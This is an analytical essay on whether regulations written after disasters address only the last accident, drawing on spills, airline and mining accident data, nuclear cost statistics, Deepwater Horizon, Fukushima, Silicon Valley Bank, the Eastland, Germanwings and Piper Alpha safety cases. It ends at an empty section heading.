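The answer for the same 20 spills depends on how they are grouped. A basin around each tank would hold the solvent from the valves, hoses, overfilled tanks, seals, weld and frozen pipe, so those 17 spills count as one kind. It would not help with the flood, the lightning or the drum. Someone else might sort the 20 spills into three groups: equipment (13), people's mistakes (4) and weather (3).

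| Grouping | Kinds that occurred once | Chance that the next spill is of an unseen kind | Chance that two spills are of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| By what failed or happened (9 kinds) | 5 | 0.25 | 0.175 |
| By whether a basin would hold the solvent (4 kinds) | 3 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Equipment, people or weather (3 kinds) | 0 | 0 | 0.485 |

The last column is calculated as if the observed shares were the true ones. The chance that two spills both come from valves is 6/20 × 6/20, or 0.09, and adding the same product for each of the other kinds gives 0.175, the chance that two spills are of the same kind. If officials wrote a rule after one spill and dealt only with that kind, the rule would cover the same share of later spills on average. A rule about the part that failed would therefore cover about one later spill in six, while a rule written in terms of basins would cover almost three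 in four.

The grouping into equipment, people and weather gives an estimate of 0, which is reassuring but useless for writing rules. No single safeguard protects against frost, floods and lightning, so "weather" is not a kind of failure as defined earlier. At the other extreme, counting the date and the make of each part gives 20 different kinds and an estimate of 1.

### Are all disasters in mature industries new?

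Sparrow's claim that every catastrophic failure is new applies only to mature regulation. Once regulators have dealt with the major causes, he argues, the remaining risks are hard to imagine and often come from several systems interacting. Regulators can then learn little more from accidents and have to study precursors, and the precursors of those precursors. Sparrow admits that this work is much easier to name than to organise or measure. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) similarly says that airlines learn less from accidents as accidents become rarer, and wants them to learn from all their operations, including those that go well.

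In the dye works example, twenty spills in ten years is two a year. If a quarter are of unseen kinds, a new kind turns up about once every two years. If regulators learn to prevent every kind they have already seen, and nothing else changes, spills fall by three quarters and every remaining spill is of a new kind.

Real regulators are less thorough. Cooke (2003) writes in *Learning from Incidents* that many disasters happened because organisations ignored precursors or failed to learn from the past. *THE STATE OF MINING*, an article in the trade journal AMSJ, reports that accidents with common features recur in mining, aviation, oil and healthcare. Chernobyl was new in that no RBMK had exploded before, but the reactor's designers had known about both faults for years. Sparrow's "all" is therefore too strong, even for old industries.

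His argument does not carry over to young industries, where regulators have not yet dealt with the major causes. The first accident is also more likely to be of a common kind than a rare one. In the example, it is six times as likely to be a valve failure as a lightning strike. If nobody replaces the valves, more of them will fail, so a rule aimed at the first accident can be quite valuable. But the rule will still miss a lot, because with the nine kinds of spill in the example, the second spill is of a different kind from the first about five times in six, even if the technology stays the same.

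### Airlines learn more from varied accidents

Haunschild and Sullivan tested whether airlines learn more from similar accidents or from different ones. They studied 310 American airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997. An incident is a less serious event that affected safety or could have done so. Two coders read the official reports and sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error, turbulence and poor maintenance. The researchers measured the variety of causes with a standard formula:

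variety = −Σ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ, where Pᵢ is the share of causes in category i

An accident with one cause scores 0, and one with four different causes scores 1.39. The researchers compared the variety in an airline's events over the previous three years with its current rate of accidents and incidents. They adjusted for the airline's size, age and profits, and for the number and severity of its past events.

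Airlines with more varied experience later had lower event rates and fewer pilot errors. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety across an airline's events was associated with about 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of 4.07. The same increase in variety within individual events was associated with about 0.88 fewer.

One airline executive gave the researchers an example of how this might work. Within a year, a pilot took off without removing ice from the aircraft, and a maintenance crew forgot to put back some engine covers, so both engines lost oil in flight. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline looked for a common cause and found that its staff were under pressure to leave on time. After the first accident alone, the airline might have just told pilots to remove the ice.

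Airlines that had made more errors of a given type did not later make fewer of them, except in accidents with a single cause. This seems to conflict with Sparrow's view that an investigation teaches everything needed to prevent a repeat. But the test measured what each airline learned from its own accidents, so it could easily miss the effect of a rule that improved all airlines at once. Variety made no difference to the accident rates of major carriers, which fell as the whole industry gained experience. Haunschild and Sullivan list better technology, changes in regulation and learning across the industry as possible reasons for the fall.

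The link between variety and safety may also exist partly because becoming safer makes an airline's accidents more varied. An airline that has already dealt with its most common problems will have fewer accidents, and the ones it still has will be more varied. The researchers checked for permanent differences between airlines, but an airline that was steadily improving could still produce this pattern.

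The causes of accidents became more varied across the industry during the period. Airlines may have fixed the simple causes, as Sparrow would expect. The researchers also suggest that aircraft had become more complex, that new rules had moved errors to other parts of the system, or that investigators had become more willing to name several causes. Their data could not show which explanation was right.

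### Coal mines forget within five years

Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, asked whether experience of disaster makes organisations better at preventing the next one. BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster, BYU study on mine safety finds Crandall Canyon*, a summary from his university, reports that he used federal records of 938 fatal accidents in a sample of 20,864 American coal mines from 1983 to 2006. He found these effects on a mine's chance of a fatal accident:

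| Earlier event | Reduction in the chance | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accident at the same mine | About 85% | Two years, then faded; gone after about five |
| Minor accident at the same mine | 7% | One year |
| Fatal accident at another American mine | About 2.5% to 3% | Grew stronger after three or four years, then tapered off |

Most of the benefit seems to come from the 3% reduction at other mines, because the 85% reduction applies only to the mine that had the accident. By Madsen's figures, an average mine has a fatal accident once in 250 years, so an 85% reduction for two years prevents about 0.007 accidents. The whole country had about 39 fatal accidents a year, and 3% of those is more than one a year. The comparison is rough, because a mine that has just had a fatal accident is probably more dangerous than average. Rules can also apply to mines that did not have the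 accident, and the summary from Madsen's university suggests that stricter regulation probably explains why the effect on those mines grew after three or four years.

Madsen was surprised that the lessons of an accident faded so quickly at mines. He notes that 37% of the industry's workers leave their jobs each year. If the people who leave a mine are typical of its workforce, about 40% of those employed there at the time of an accident remain after two years and about 10% after five. This matches the timing of the decline, though it does not prove that turnover caused it.

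His data also could not show how the mines had become safer. He thinks a death reminds miners of the danger and makes them pay more attention to existing procedures. Miners who are more careful might avoid several kinds of accident at once, and he counted fatal accidents of every kind. A written rule covers only what its authors put in it, but it stays in force after the people who remember the accident have left.

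### Fewer nuclear accidents, but a few enormous ones

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette collected accidents and incidents from across the nuclear industry and estimated the cost of each in dollars. They concentrated on events that cost at least $20 million, because records of smaller ones are less complete. Their main study, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017), found that the rate of such events per reactor had fallen since the 1970s, with a significant drop after Chernobyl. The rate then settled at around 0.003 per reactor per year, or just over one event a year worldwide.

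*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) found an average of 0.55 nuclear incidents per year in the early decades, 3.6 between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and slightly above 2 after Chernobyl. By this measure the industry seems to have become more dangerous, but it also had far more reactors, so counting incidents per reactor makes a large difference.

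The cost of accidents followed a different pattern. In an earlier version of their study, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), the researchers compared 44 events before 1980 with 59 afterwards, to see what had changed after Three Mile Island. The median cost fell from $283 million to $77 million. But very expensive events became a larger part of the picture, and after 1980 the costs roughly followed a Pareto distribution:

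share of events that cost more than x = (20 ÷ x)^α, with x in millions of dollars and α about 0.55

Under this formula, 28% of events above $20 million cost more than $200 million, 8% more than $2 billion and 2% more than $20 billion. When α is below 1, the average cost has no finite value, so past averages are a poor guide to future losses. Serious events became rarer after Chernobyl, but the researchers found no further change in the distribution, so those that did happen were as likely as before to be enormous.

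In 2016 the researchers wrote that past reforms had "apparently spawned" these extreme accidents. Their evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. The reforms that followed Three Mile Island could not have created the faults behind Chernobyl, because the first RBMK was already running in 1975. The researchers also accept that operators probably reported more small events after Three Mile Island, which would lower the median cost without making any plant safer. Better reporting cannot explain Chernobyl or the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, but those are only two events, which together account for 84% of the damage in the 2016 data.

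The estimated costs are uncertain too. *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* (2016), a newsletter article by the same researchers, puts the cost of Chernobyl at about $32 billion, while their list of the most expensive events, published by the University of Sussex, puts it at $259 billion. The difference changes the total damage enormously but has much less effect on α, which depends on the logarithms of the costs. Multiplying the cost of one event by eight, in a set of about sixty, hardly changes α.

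Some nuclear experts reject such statistics altogether because the industry changes its plants after each accident, so the next accident happens in a different kind of plant. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* makes a similar point and adds that the accident frequency depends heavily on the years one chooses. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers' customers all learn from accidents too, yet insurers still find stable patterns in their losses.

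That reply works better for the hundred or so events above $20 million than for the largest ones. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, counts two major accidents in over 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) in its *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*. With a standard 95% confidence interval, that record fits a true rate anywhere between about one accident in 2,800 reactor-years and one in 83,000. Wheatley and colleagues also changed their forecast considerably. In 2015 they gave a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, and in 2017 they changed the period to between 60 and 150 years. Neither forecast accounts for safety improvements made since Fukushima, because too little time had passed to measure their effect.

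## What failed next

Accident rates describe a whole industry and cannot show whether one particular rule was too narrow. To judge a rule, a critic has to follow it to the next accident and ask what its makers were aiming at, what failed next, whether the rule applied to that failure, and whether it helped or did harm anyway. For six well-known sets of rules the answers are mixed:

| Rules | Aim | What failed next | Did the rules apply? | Help or harm |
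|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Oil Pollution Act, after a tanker grounding in 1989 | Safer tankers and a better response to spills | An offshore well, 2010 | The response system did; the tanker rules did not | Fewer tanker spills, but little help at the well |
| Nuclear conventions and RBMK repairs, after Chernobyl | Warning, assistance and the faults of one reactor type | Flooding and loss of power at Fukushima, 2011 | The conventions did; the repairs did not | Help after the accident, no prevention |
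| Bank liquidity rules, after 2008 | Enough cash for a month of heavy withdrawals | A run on Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | The main one did not, because of an exemption | Disputed |
| Bank capital rules, after 2008 | Banks that can absorb losses | Markets in March 2020 | To banks, but not to investment funds | Banks held up, with public support |
| Lifeboat rules, after the *Titanic* | Boats for more of the passengers | Stability of the *Eastland*, 1915 | No | Extra weight high on an unstable ship |
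| Locked cockpit doors, after September 2001 | Keeping attackers out | A pilot inside the cockpit, 2015 | No | The door shut out the captain |

### Double hulls and the Macondo well

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year, and the National Academies list better tanker design, changes in operations and greater preparedness among its aims. Its best-known requirement is the double hull, a second steel skin between the cargo and the sea, so that a rock can tear the outer hull without releasing oil. According to NOAA, the American ocean and weather agency, several of the Act's sections deal with ships' crews, pilots and communication equipment, and one deals with a national system for planning and response.

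The tanker rules seem to have worked. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) found that double hulls had become the industry standard after the Act and later changes to international shipping rules. The Congressional Research Service (2009) reported that the number and volume of oil spills had fallen, in some cases dramatically. It said the *Exxon Valdez* spill played a large part in prompting measures that contributed to the decline.

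A year after that report, the Macondo well blew out under 5,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico. More than four million barrels of oil escaped, about 15 times as much as the *Exxon Valdez* spilled. Double hulls, which protect tankers, could not have prevented it. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling traced the blowout to a series of mistakes by BP and two of its contractors.

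The Act's response system did apply, but it worked poorly. The commission noted that 21 years after the *Exxon Valdez*, crews were still using floating barriers, chemicals that break up oil and machines that skim it off the surface, with limited effect. A Coast Guard review said the system had dealt effectively with about 1,500 spills a year since 1990, but found that planning for an uncontrolled release from an offshore well was deficient. The Coast Guard has a large role in responding to spills, so in praising the system it was partly judging its own work.

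It is less clear whether Congress should have foreseen this in 1990. The commission says that the industry moved into deep water faster than companies and the government improved safety, so part of the danger arose after Congress had passed the Act. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* argues that oil spills differ enough to need distinct measures, and on that view a law mainly about tankers was reasonable. The Act left room for separate rules on wells, and the offshore regulator tried to introduce them through its proposals for safety cases, but it met resistance every time. The bigger mistake was therefore to leave drilling under old rules for two decades. The commission thinks that the absence of major crises in those years gave the industry a false sense of security.

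### Flooding at Fukushima

On 7 March 2011 Yukiya Amano, the director general of the IAEA, told its board that nuclear safety had improved significantly worldwide since Chernobyl (IAEA, 2011). Four days later an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan.

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and most plants need electricity to pump the water that cools it. Ten days after the Fukushima accident, in the IAEA's *Introductory Statement to Board of Governors* (2011), Amano described a site that had been seriously damaged by flood water and mostly without power. The repairs to the RBMKs could not have helped, because Fukushima had a different type of reactor and its trouble did not begin with control rods or a power surge.

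Engineers had considered the loss of power long before the 2011 Fukushima accident. The test at Chernobyl was meant to prepare for it. Anyone drafting a broad rule after Chernobyl could have considered the test's purpose as well as its outcome, and asked what else might leave a plant without electricity. Flooding would have been an obvious answer.

The 1986 conventions applied and worked roughly as intended. Amano said they had guided the agency's work. Its emergency centre started up as soon as news of the earthquake arrived, more than a dozen countries offered help, and a team from the agency was soon measuring radiation near the plant. To prevent accidents, governments had adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety eight years after Chernobyl, but Amano reminded the board that each country still applied safety measures voluntarily and that the agency was not a "nuclear safety watchdog".

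In the same speech, Amano said of the international framework for emergency response, "It reflects the realities of the 1980s, not of the 21st century." He complained that television and the internet now spread news of an accident, accurate or not, faster than the agency could check it. The framework did look backward in this respect, because its drafters in 1986 were dealing with a government that had kept quiet for days. Critics of backward-looking rules can cite his remark on this point, but it is not evidence about the design of nuclear plants or their protection from the sea. Amano also had a reason to blame the framework, since he was answering criticism of his agency's response.

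Governments soon turned to the danger the earlier measures had left out. The Diplomatic Courier reported in April 2011 that the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety had agreed to reconsider their protection against "extreme external events" such as tsunamis.

### The exemption for Silicon Valley Bank

During the 2008 financial crisis many banks ran short of cash. Regulators responded with the liquidity coverage ratio:

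liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflow expected in 30 days of stress

Liquid assets are cash and securities that a bank can quickly sell. The full rule requires a ratio of at least 100%, so that a bank can survive a bad month without help.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank with many technology companies as customers, had assets of $209 billion at the end of 2022. Much of this was in long-term government bonds and mortgage securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. For example, a ten-year government bond that pays 1% a year falls to about 75.5 cents on the dollar if new bonds pay 4% (Russo, 2023, *Tailoring Liquidity Rules Did Not Cause the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*). On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to ask for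 another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed the bank that morning.

This looks like a liquidity rule failing at the one thing it was for, but the rule did not apply to SVB. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which banks automatically came under the strictest standards, and in 2019 the Federal Reserve sorted large banks into four categories. SVB fell into the lightest. A bank in that category had to meet a liquidity coverage ratio only if it had at least $50 billion of short-term funding from wholesale lenders, by a weighted measure. According to the Federal Reserve, SVB crossed this line in December 2022, but it would have had until late 2023 to comply, and then only with a version set at 70% of the full requirement. The review also worked out what the older rules would have meant for the bank:

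| | Rules in force in March 2023 | Rules before the changes of 2018 and 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity coverage ratio | None yet | Full |
| SVB's estimated ratio, February 2023 | 102.5% on the reduced version | 82.6% on the full version |
| The bank's own liquidity stress tests | Every three months | Every month |
| First stress test by the Federal Reserve | 2024 | 2020 |
| Losses on bonds available for sale | SVB could leave them out of its capital | SVB would have had to count them |
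| Main capital ratio, end of 2022 | 12.1% | 10.4% |

SVB still had to hold enough liquid assets to pass its own liquidity stress tests, but it held too little. The older rules applied the full liquidity ratio to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. SVB would have qualified only through its foreign business, which it might have trimmed to avoid the rule.

The Federal Reserve concluded that the changes had created a weaker framework for a bank like SVB. Russo, the Republican chief economist of a congressional committee, disagrees. By one estimate, the rule would have assumed outflows of $71 billion in 30 days. Customers withdrew or were about to withdraw $142 billion in two days, so Russo calculates that SVB would have needed a ratio of 200%.

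The Federal Reserve's figures support the same conclusion. It put SVB's shortfall in February at about $14 billion, with liquid assets equal to 82.6% of expected outflows. That implies expected outflows of about $80 billion and liquid assets of about $66 billion. If SVB had complied fully, it would have held $80 billion against withdrawals of $142 billion. Assuming it could turn the assets into cash in time, it could have paid everyone on the first day but would have run out on the second.

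Russo's other calculation is much weaker. He models the growth of SVB's deposits with a normal distribution and concludes that meeting the full ratio would have reduced the chance of running out of cash by less than one percentage point. But that chance was only 0.7% in his stressed scenario, so a fall of 0.6 points removes most of it. The model also makes the actual run almost impossible. With his estimates of average growth and variation, a fall in deposits that large is more than 23 standard deviations below the average. The model therefore can't show how much meeting the full ratio would have helped against such a run.

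Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, says that more deposits left SVB in a single day than the liquidity rule's drafters had expected to leave in a month. On the estimates above, the $42 billion withdrawn on 9 March did not exceed that monthly amount, so he seems to be counting the withdrawals expected on the 10th. Either way, the drafters had pictured a slower run. The Congressional Research Service (2023) doubted that the ratio was "geared to catching the sort of problems experienced by SVB", and said the same of a companion rule on stable funding. The Federal Reserve estimated that SVB would have met the companion rule.

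SVB's problems also went beyond liquidity. Kupiec (2023) argued in Senate testimony that public filings showed SVB was probably insolvent at market prices before the run, and that the 2018 law had nothing to do with its failure. The liquidity rule treats government bonds as among the safest assets a bank can hold. That is right when the danger is that borrowers will default, as in 2008, but not when interest rates rise sharply.

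Supervisors had noticed some of this. They recorded six findings about SVB's liquidity management in late 2021 and three more about its board and risk controls in May 2022. In a letter introducing the review, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers first but added that its own supervisors had failed to act forcefully enough.

SVB is poor evidence that the rules written after the 2008 crisis missed the next failure, because lawmakers and regulators had exempted the bank from the main one. The original rule would probably have forced SVB to hold more cash or revealed a shortfall that was hard to ignore. It very likely would not have stopped a run that fast.

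### Bank capital in 2020

The capital rules written after 2008, which required banks to fund more of their business with capital, did better when the Covid-19 pandemic hit in March 2020. The large banks kept lending and did not need rescues. The worst trouble was outside the banks. Investors withdrew money from money market funds, which hold short-term debt and promise quick access to cash. Hedge funds and others sold government bonds so quickly that the Federal Reserve stepped in to buy them.

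The banks did not fail as they had in 2008, and preventing that was the purpose of the rules. A critic could still count this episode as another miss, because regulators had strengthened the banks and the trouble appeared elsewhere. It was also a milder test than it seemed, because governments supported wages and businesses, which spared the banks many bad loans.

The same protection did not cover the falling value of SVB's bonds. The bank exceeded its required capital ratios from 2017 to 2022, but the ratios left out this decline, so the problem did not show up in them.

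### Lifeboats on the *Eastland*

The *Titanic* sank in April 1912 without enough lifeboats. That month the American Steamboat Inspection Service began to base the number of boats on how many passengers a ship carried instead of on its tonnage. In March 1915 Congress passed the Seamen's Act, which required more boats and rafts on passenger ships from that November.

The *Eastland*, an excursion steamer on the Great Lakes, had been unstable for years. *Remembering the Eastland* (Christensen, 2015), a retired Coast Guard captain's account, describes how the ship almost capsized in 1904. It had too few lifeboats under the 1912 rule, so its owners had to cut its capacity from 2,200 passengers to 2,000 for the 1913 season. They worried that the new Act would reduce its capacity further, so in early July 1915 they added three lifeboats and six rafts. An inspector then allowed the ship to carry 2,500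 passengers.

On 24 July, with about that many on board, the *Eastland* tipped to one side at its dock in Chicago, recovered twice, and then rolled over, killing 844 people.

A ship becomes less stable as its centre of gravity rises, so the height of a weight matters as well as its size. Twelve tons placed ten metres above the centre of gravity raise it about as much as 40 tons three metres above. The new boats and rafts weighed 10 to 14 tons and sat on the top deck. That spring the owners had also laid 30 to 60 tons of concrete on lower decks to strengthen rotting wood. The 500 passengers added since 1913 may have mattered more than the boats, because at an assumed 150 pounds each they would weigh about 37 tons.

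Historians accept the link with the *Titanic* as one of several causes. *Eastland: Legacy of the 'Titanic'* (Hilton 1995), the main history of the disaster, makes the link in its subtitle, and a review quoted by its publisher blames both the ship's alterations and the added boats. Christensen thinks the original design and later changes were enough to make an accident inevitable. The Seamen's Act was not yet in force, which weakens the simplest account, that the Act sank the ship. The owners added the boats early because they wanted to carry more people. The 1912 rule made this profitable, since each new boat let the ship carry more passengers and inspectors did not have to check whether it could carry the weight.

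In December 1913, A. A. Schantz, an executive of another Great Lakes shipping company, warned a Senate committee that the bill would make ships top-heavy and probably cause one to capsize. He had a commercial reason to oppose it, so senators had reason to doubt him, but they could have settled the matter with a test. The inspection service had no power to require one, and according to Smithsonian Magazine, nobody checked the *Eastland*'s stability after the lifeboats were added.

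Within two weeks of the disaster, Chicago required such tests for large steamers. On the first ship tested, workers moved 7,500 sandbags of 100 pounds each to one side of the upper decks, and the ship leaned 12 degrees, which the experts on board considered safe. The same kind of test in early July would have been a cheap way to find out whether the *Eastland* could carry its new boats and passengers.

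### The door that locked out the captain

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments required airlines to fit cockpit doors that could withstand bullets, grenade fragments and people trying to break in. The pilots had to be able to lock and unlock the door from their seats. The crew outside could request entry with an emergency code in case both pilots were unconscious, but a pilot could refuse the request with a switch.

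On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight deliberately flew it into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Two days later, *How the Germanwings Co-Pilot Was Able to Lock Himself In* (Sanburn, 2015) linked the crash to the security measures of 2001. The French accident investigators' *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (BEA, 2016) gives the timing. Twenty-nine seconds after the captain left the cockpit, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. About four minutes after the captain left, someone outside pressed the buzzer to ask for entry, and a minute later the knocking began.

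The people who designed the door rule had considered the risks it might add. According to the BEA, an American team of aircraft designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants judged these risks small compared with the danger of an intruder, and the American aviation authority agreed. But pilots had already endangered their own flights. The BEA lists 12 events since 1980 in which a crew member deliberately caused a crash, may have done so, or endangered the flight because of a mental disorder. Seven of them took place before September 2001.

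The same list makes it harder to know what an unlocked door would have changed. In 1999 the captain of an EgyptAir flight returned to the cockpit and struggled with a co-pilot who was holding the nose down, but the aircraft still crashed, killing 217 people. A locked door can also keep out a pilot who has become dangerous. In 2012 a JetBlue captain who had begun to talk incoherently left the cockpit and tried to get back in with his code. Passengers restrained him while the first officer and an off-duty captain landed the aircraft.

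The Germanwings crash had a clear precursor 16 months earlier. In November 2013, the captain of an Embraer jet from the Mozambican airline LAM was alone in the cockpit when the autopilot was set to descend to the ground. The recorder picked up knocking and attempts to get in. All 33 people on board died.

A simple addition to the rule could also have required two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. The European aviation safety agency recommended this three days after the crash. Airlines in many countries already did it and had reported no problems. It would not have been a sure remedy, because in crashes in 1982 and 1994 a second pilot was in the cockpit and could not stop the first. A European task force thought that better medical checks and support for pilots would help more than any change to the doors.

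The investigators decided against recommending a new door. "A door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides," they said, according to FlightGlobal. They considered an attack from the cabin the greater threat. They may well be right, but nobody can count the hijackings that locked doors have prevented.

### Why a list of misses gives no miss rate

Every disaster above is famous, and people remember the rules that preceded it because the disaster happened. Cases chosen this way can show how a rule misses a hazard or does harm, but not how often this happens.

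The dye works example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that every tank now has a basin, and that over ten years there are 50 accidents that would have sent solvent into the river if there were no basins. Forty are leaks of the sort a basin can catch, and the basins hold 36 of them while four overflow. The other ten are caused by floods, lightning strikes and mislabelled drums, which no basin can stop. The newspapers report 14 spills, and ten of these, or 71%, were outside the rule. But only ten of all 50 accidents, or 20%, were outside it. If engineers improve the basins so that they catch all 40 leaks, the newspapers will report only the other ten spills, and the rule will appear to cover none of the accidents that happen.

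To find the real share, someone has to count the times the safeguard worked. That means counting the 36 times a basin filled with solvent and was pumped out the next morning, the oil tanker groundings that tore only the outer hull, and the intruders who gave up at the cockpit door.

In *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret* (2017), Lori Bennear, an economist at Duke University, studies the reaction that produces such lists. She uses "policy regret" for the feeling after a crisis that officials had underestimated a risk and done too little about it. People then tend to believe that officials should have known about the weakness and fixed it beforehand, and they push for major reforms. One of her examples is New Orleans, where the flood defences that failed in Hurricane Katrina had been designed for "standard" hurricanes.

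Sometimes the regret is fair, as with the designers of the RBMK, who did know. In other cases officials may have made a sensible decision and been unlucky. Since 1981, American agencies have had to compare the costs and benefits of their most expensive rules. *Economic Analysis and Policy Regret* (Bennear 2014), an earlier talk, names two recurring problems with such analysis: extreme events are more common than a bell curve suggests, and they tend to happen together. Russo's model of bank deposits has the first problem, and a bank run, in which each withdrawal encourages the next, shows the second.

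After a disaster, Bennear asks whether it was a "bad draw" or a "new world": a rare event under the old conditions, or a sign that the danger has grown. She warns that it can take time to tell. Suppose regulators are 90% sure that a certain accident happens about once in 200 years across their industry, and think there is a 10% chance that new technology has made it once in 20 years. Then an accident happens within ten years. The chance of at least one in that time is about 5% at the old rate and 39% at the new one, so the probability of a new world becomes:

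(0.10 × 0.39) ÷ (0.10 × 0.39 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.46

One accident has raised the probability from 10% to a little under half. Ten more years without an accident would lower it only to about 36%.

When the meaning of an event is unclear, Bennear suggests that officials "deflect and reflect". They can relieve political pressure with symbolic steps or measures they would have taken anyway, avoid committing to a response that may not fit, and start collecting the data they will need next time. This is good advice where officials can keep working on the problem. But if Coffee is right that reform is possible only while the public is angry, officials who deflect may lose their one opportunity, and the companies they regulate will welcome the delay. Symbolic steps also mislead the people they are meant to reassure.

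A proper test of the criticism would start with rules instead of disasters. Researchers would list every major safety rule introduced in an industry over several decades, including those from years without disasters, and follow each for the same length of time. They would count the later accidents and near misses inside and outside each rule's scope, and any that the rule helped to cause. If rules written after disasters missed no more than the others, the problem would be rule-making in general, not its timing.

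To learn whether a rule helped, researchers also need a similar place without it. If spills fall from 20 to eight in a country that requires basins and from 20 to 15 in a similar country that does not, the basins probably prevented about seven spills. This assumes that the two countries would otherwise have changed in the same way. The *Policy Shock* project compared countries. Wiener (2014), one of its leaders, described its case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan, in which researchers examined what kind of regulatory change followed crises and with what consequences.

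But countries copy each other's rules, which spoils the comparison. International shipping rules followed the American law on double hulls within a few years, so tankers elsewhere could soon no longer serve as a comparison group. And for disasters as rare as a reactor explosion, researchers would have to wait decades for enough cases in any country. They would learn more from comparing precursors, if operators everywhere reported them the same way.

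## Rules that reached beyond the accident behind them

Governments have sometimes responded to a disaster with rules meant to cover other accidents too. After the Piper Alpha fire, Britain made oil companies argue that their operations on each platform were safe. European lawmakers kept adding to a list of dangerous substances, health ministers replaced a list of diseases with a general test, and nuclear regulators required plants to prepare for losing power from any cause. These rules cover far more than a rule about one valve would, but each depends on something that can fail.

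### Piper Alpha and the safety case

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea. On 6 July 1988, a light, flammable liquid called condensate leaked and exploded. According to Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster*, the public inquiry traced the leak to simultaneous maintenance work on a pump and a related safety valve. Pipelines from neighbouring platforms then burst and fed the fire. Within two hours, 167 men died. Sixty-one survived, some by jumping 175 feet into the sea. Many of the dead had gathered in the living quarters, where smoke overcame them as they waited for rescue.

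In 1989, the Department of Energy required emergency shut-off valves on the pipelines, a sensible prescriptive rule based on one feature of the fire. The broader change came from Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the 13-month inquiry. He made 106 recommendations (Vielvoye, 1990), and the government accepted them all. It also moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

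Until then, inspectors had enforced the same rigid rules on every installation. Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) describes the new approach, in which operators had to identify all the hazards on their own platforms and show that they could work safely. British chemical plants had already been submitting similar reports since 1984, under a European law that followed an earlier accident at Seveso in Italy.

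The current version of the rules is *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015). The safety case for a production platform must contain:

- a description of the platform, its plant, wells and pipelines, the limits within which it can operate safely, and the weather, sea and seabed conditions it may face;
- evidence that the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed how likely and how serious each is, and taken suitable measures against it;
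- the operator's system for managing safety, including the work of contractors;
- a scheme for independent checks on the equipment that matters most for safety;
- the arrangements for controlling wells, containing dangerous substances and preventing fires and explosions;
- the protection for people who have to stay on board during an emergency, including a temporary refuge, routes to it and a means of evacuation;
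- a summary of how workers helped to prepare the case.

The operator must submit the case at least six months before production starts and cannot begin until the regulator accepts it. After that, the operator must follow the procedures in the case and review it thoroughly at least every five years.

The requirement for a refuge comes from Piper Alpha, but the duty to identify every major hazard covers far more than that accident. When HSE assessed the first cases, it raised problems unrelated to a leaking pump. The operator of one floating platform replaced six mooring lines. The owner of a drilling rig could not show that the rig's risks were tolerable, so it withdrew the case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain.

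### Did safety cases save lives?

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) compared the risk of death on 13 installations before and after the improvements their operators had planned. One of them, a steel platform from 1978, had 155 people on board, which HSE doubled to 310 to include workers on leave. Each worker's estimated risk of death was 3.9 in 1,000 per year, or about 1.2 expected deaths a year among the 310. The operator calculated that the improvements would reduce the risk to 0.83 in 1,000, or about 0.26 expected deaths a year.

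Across all 13 installations, expected deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of that reduction. These figures are predictions by companies that needed HSE to accept their safety cases. HSE also acknowledged that some of the improvements had other causes, including commercial ones.

Aberdeen University researchers surveyed 21 companies for the same evaluation. Nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten of the others named Cullen's report as the main influence. The regulations had cost the industry £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. Managers of drilling companies doubted that rules written after a fire on a large production platform were relevant to them. The regulations covered drilling anyway, which was fortunate for British crews because drilling rigs were also at risk. The Macondo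 blowout destroyed one fifteen years later.

A later study, also led by Aberdeen academics, examined oil and gas leaks from 1995 to 2011. Energy Voice reports that it found a significant decline across the industry after allowing for other factors, and that the researchers had found "very little" earlier evidence connecting the reforms with better safety. But the regulations had begun to apply in 1993, so the study could not compare leaks before and after their introduction. According to the trade journal JPT, HSE's count of leaks fell from 186 in 2010 to 81 in 2014, then rose to 101 in 2016, and HSE's energy director said that several had come "perilously close to disaster".

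The regulations probably made platforms safer, since companies replaced equipment that HSE had questioned. The size of the improvement is unknown because the regulations covered every British platform, leaving none for comparison. *Safety Cases*, a review of the method, still treats it as an open question how researchers could show when safety cases work.

### The Nimrod's safety case

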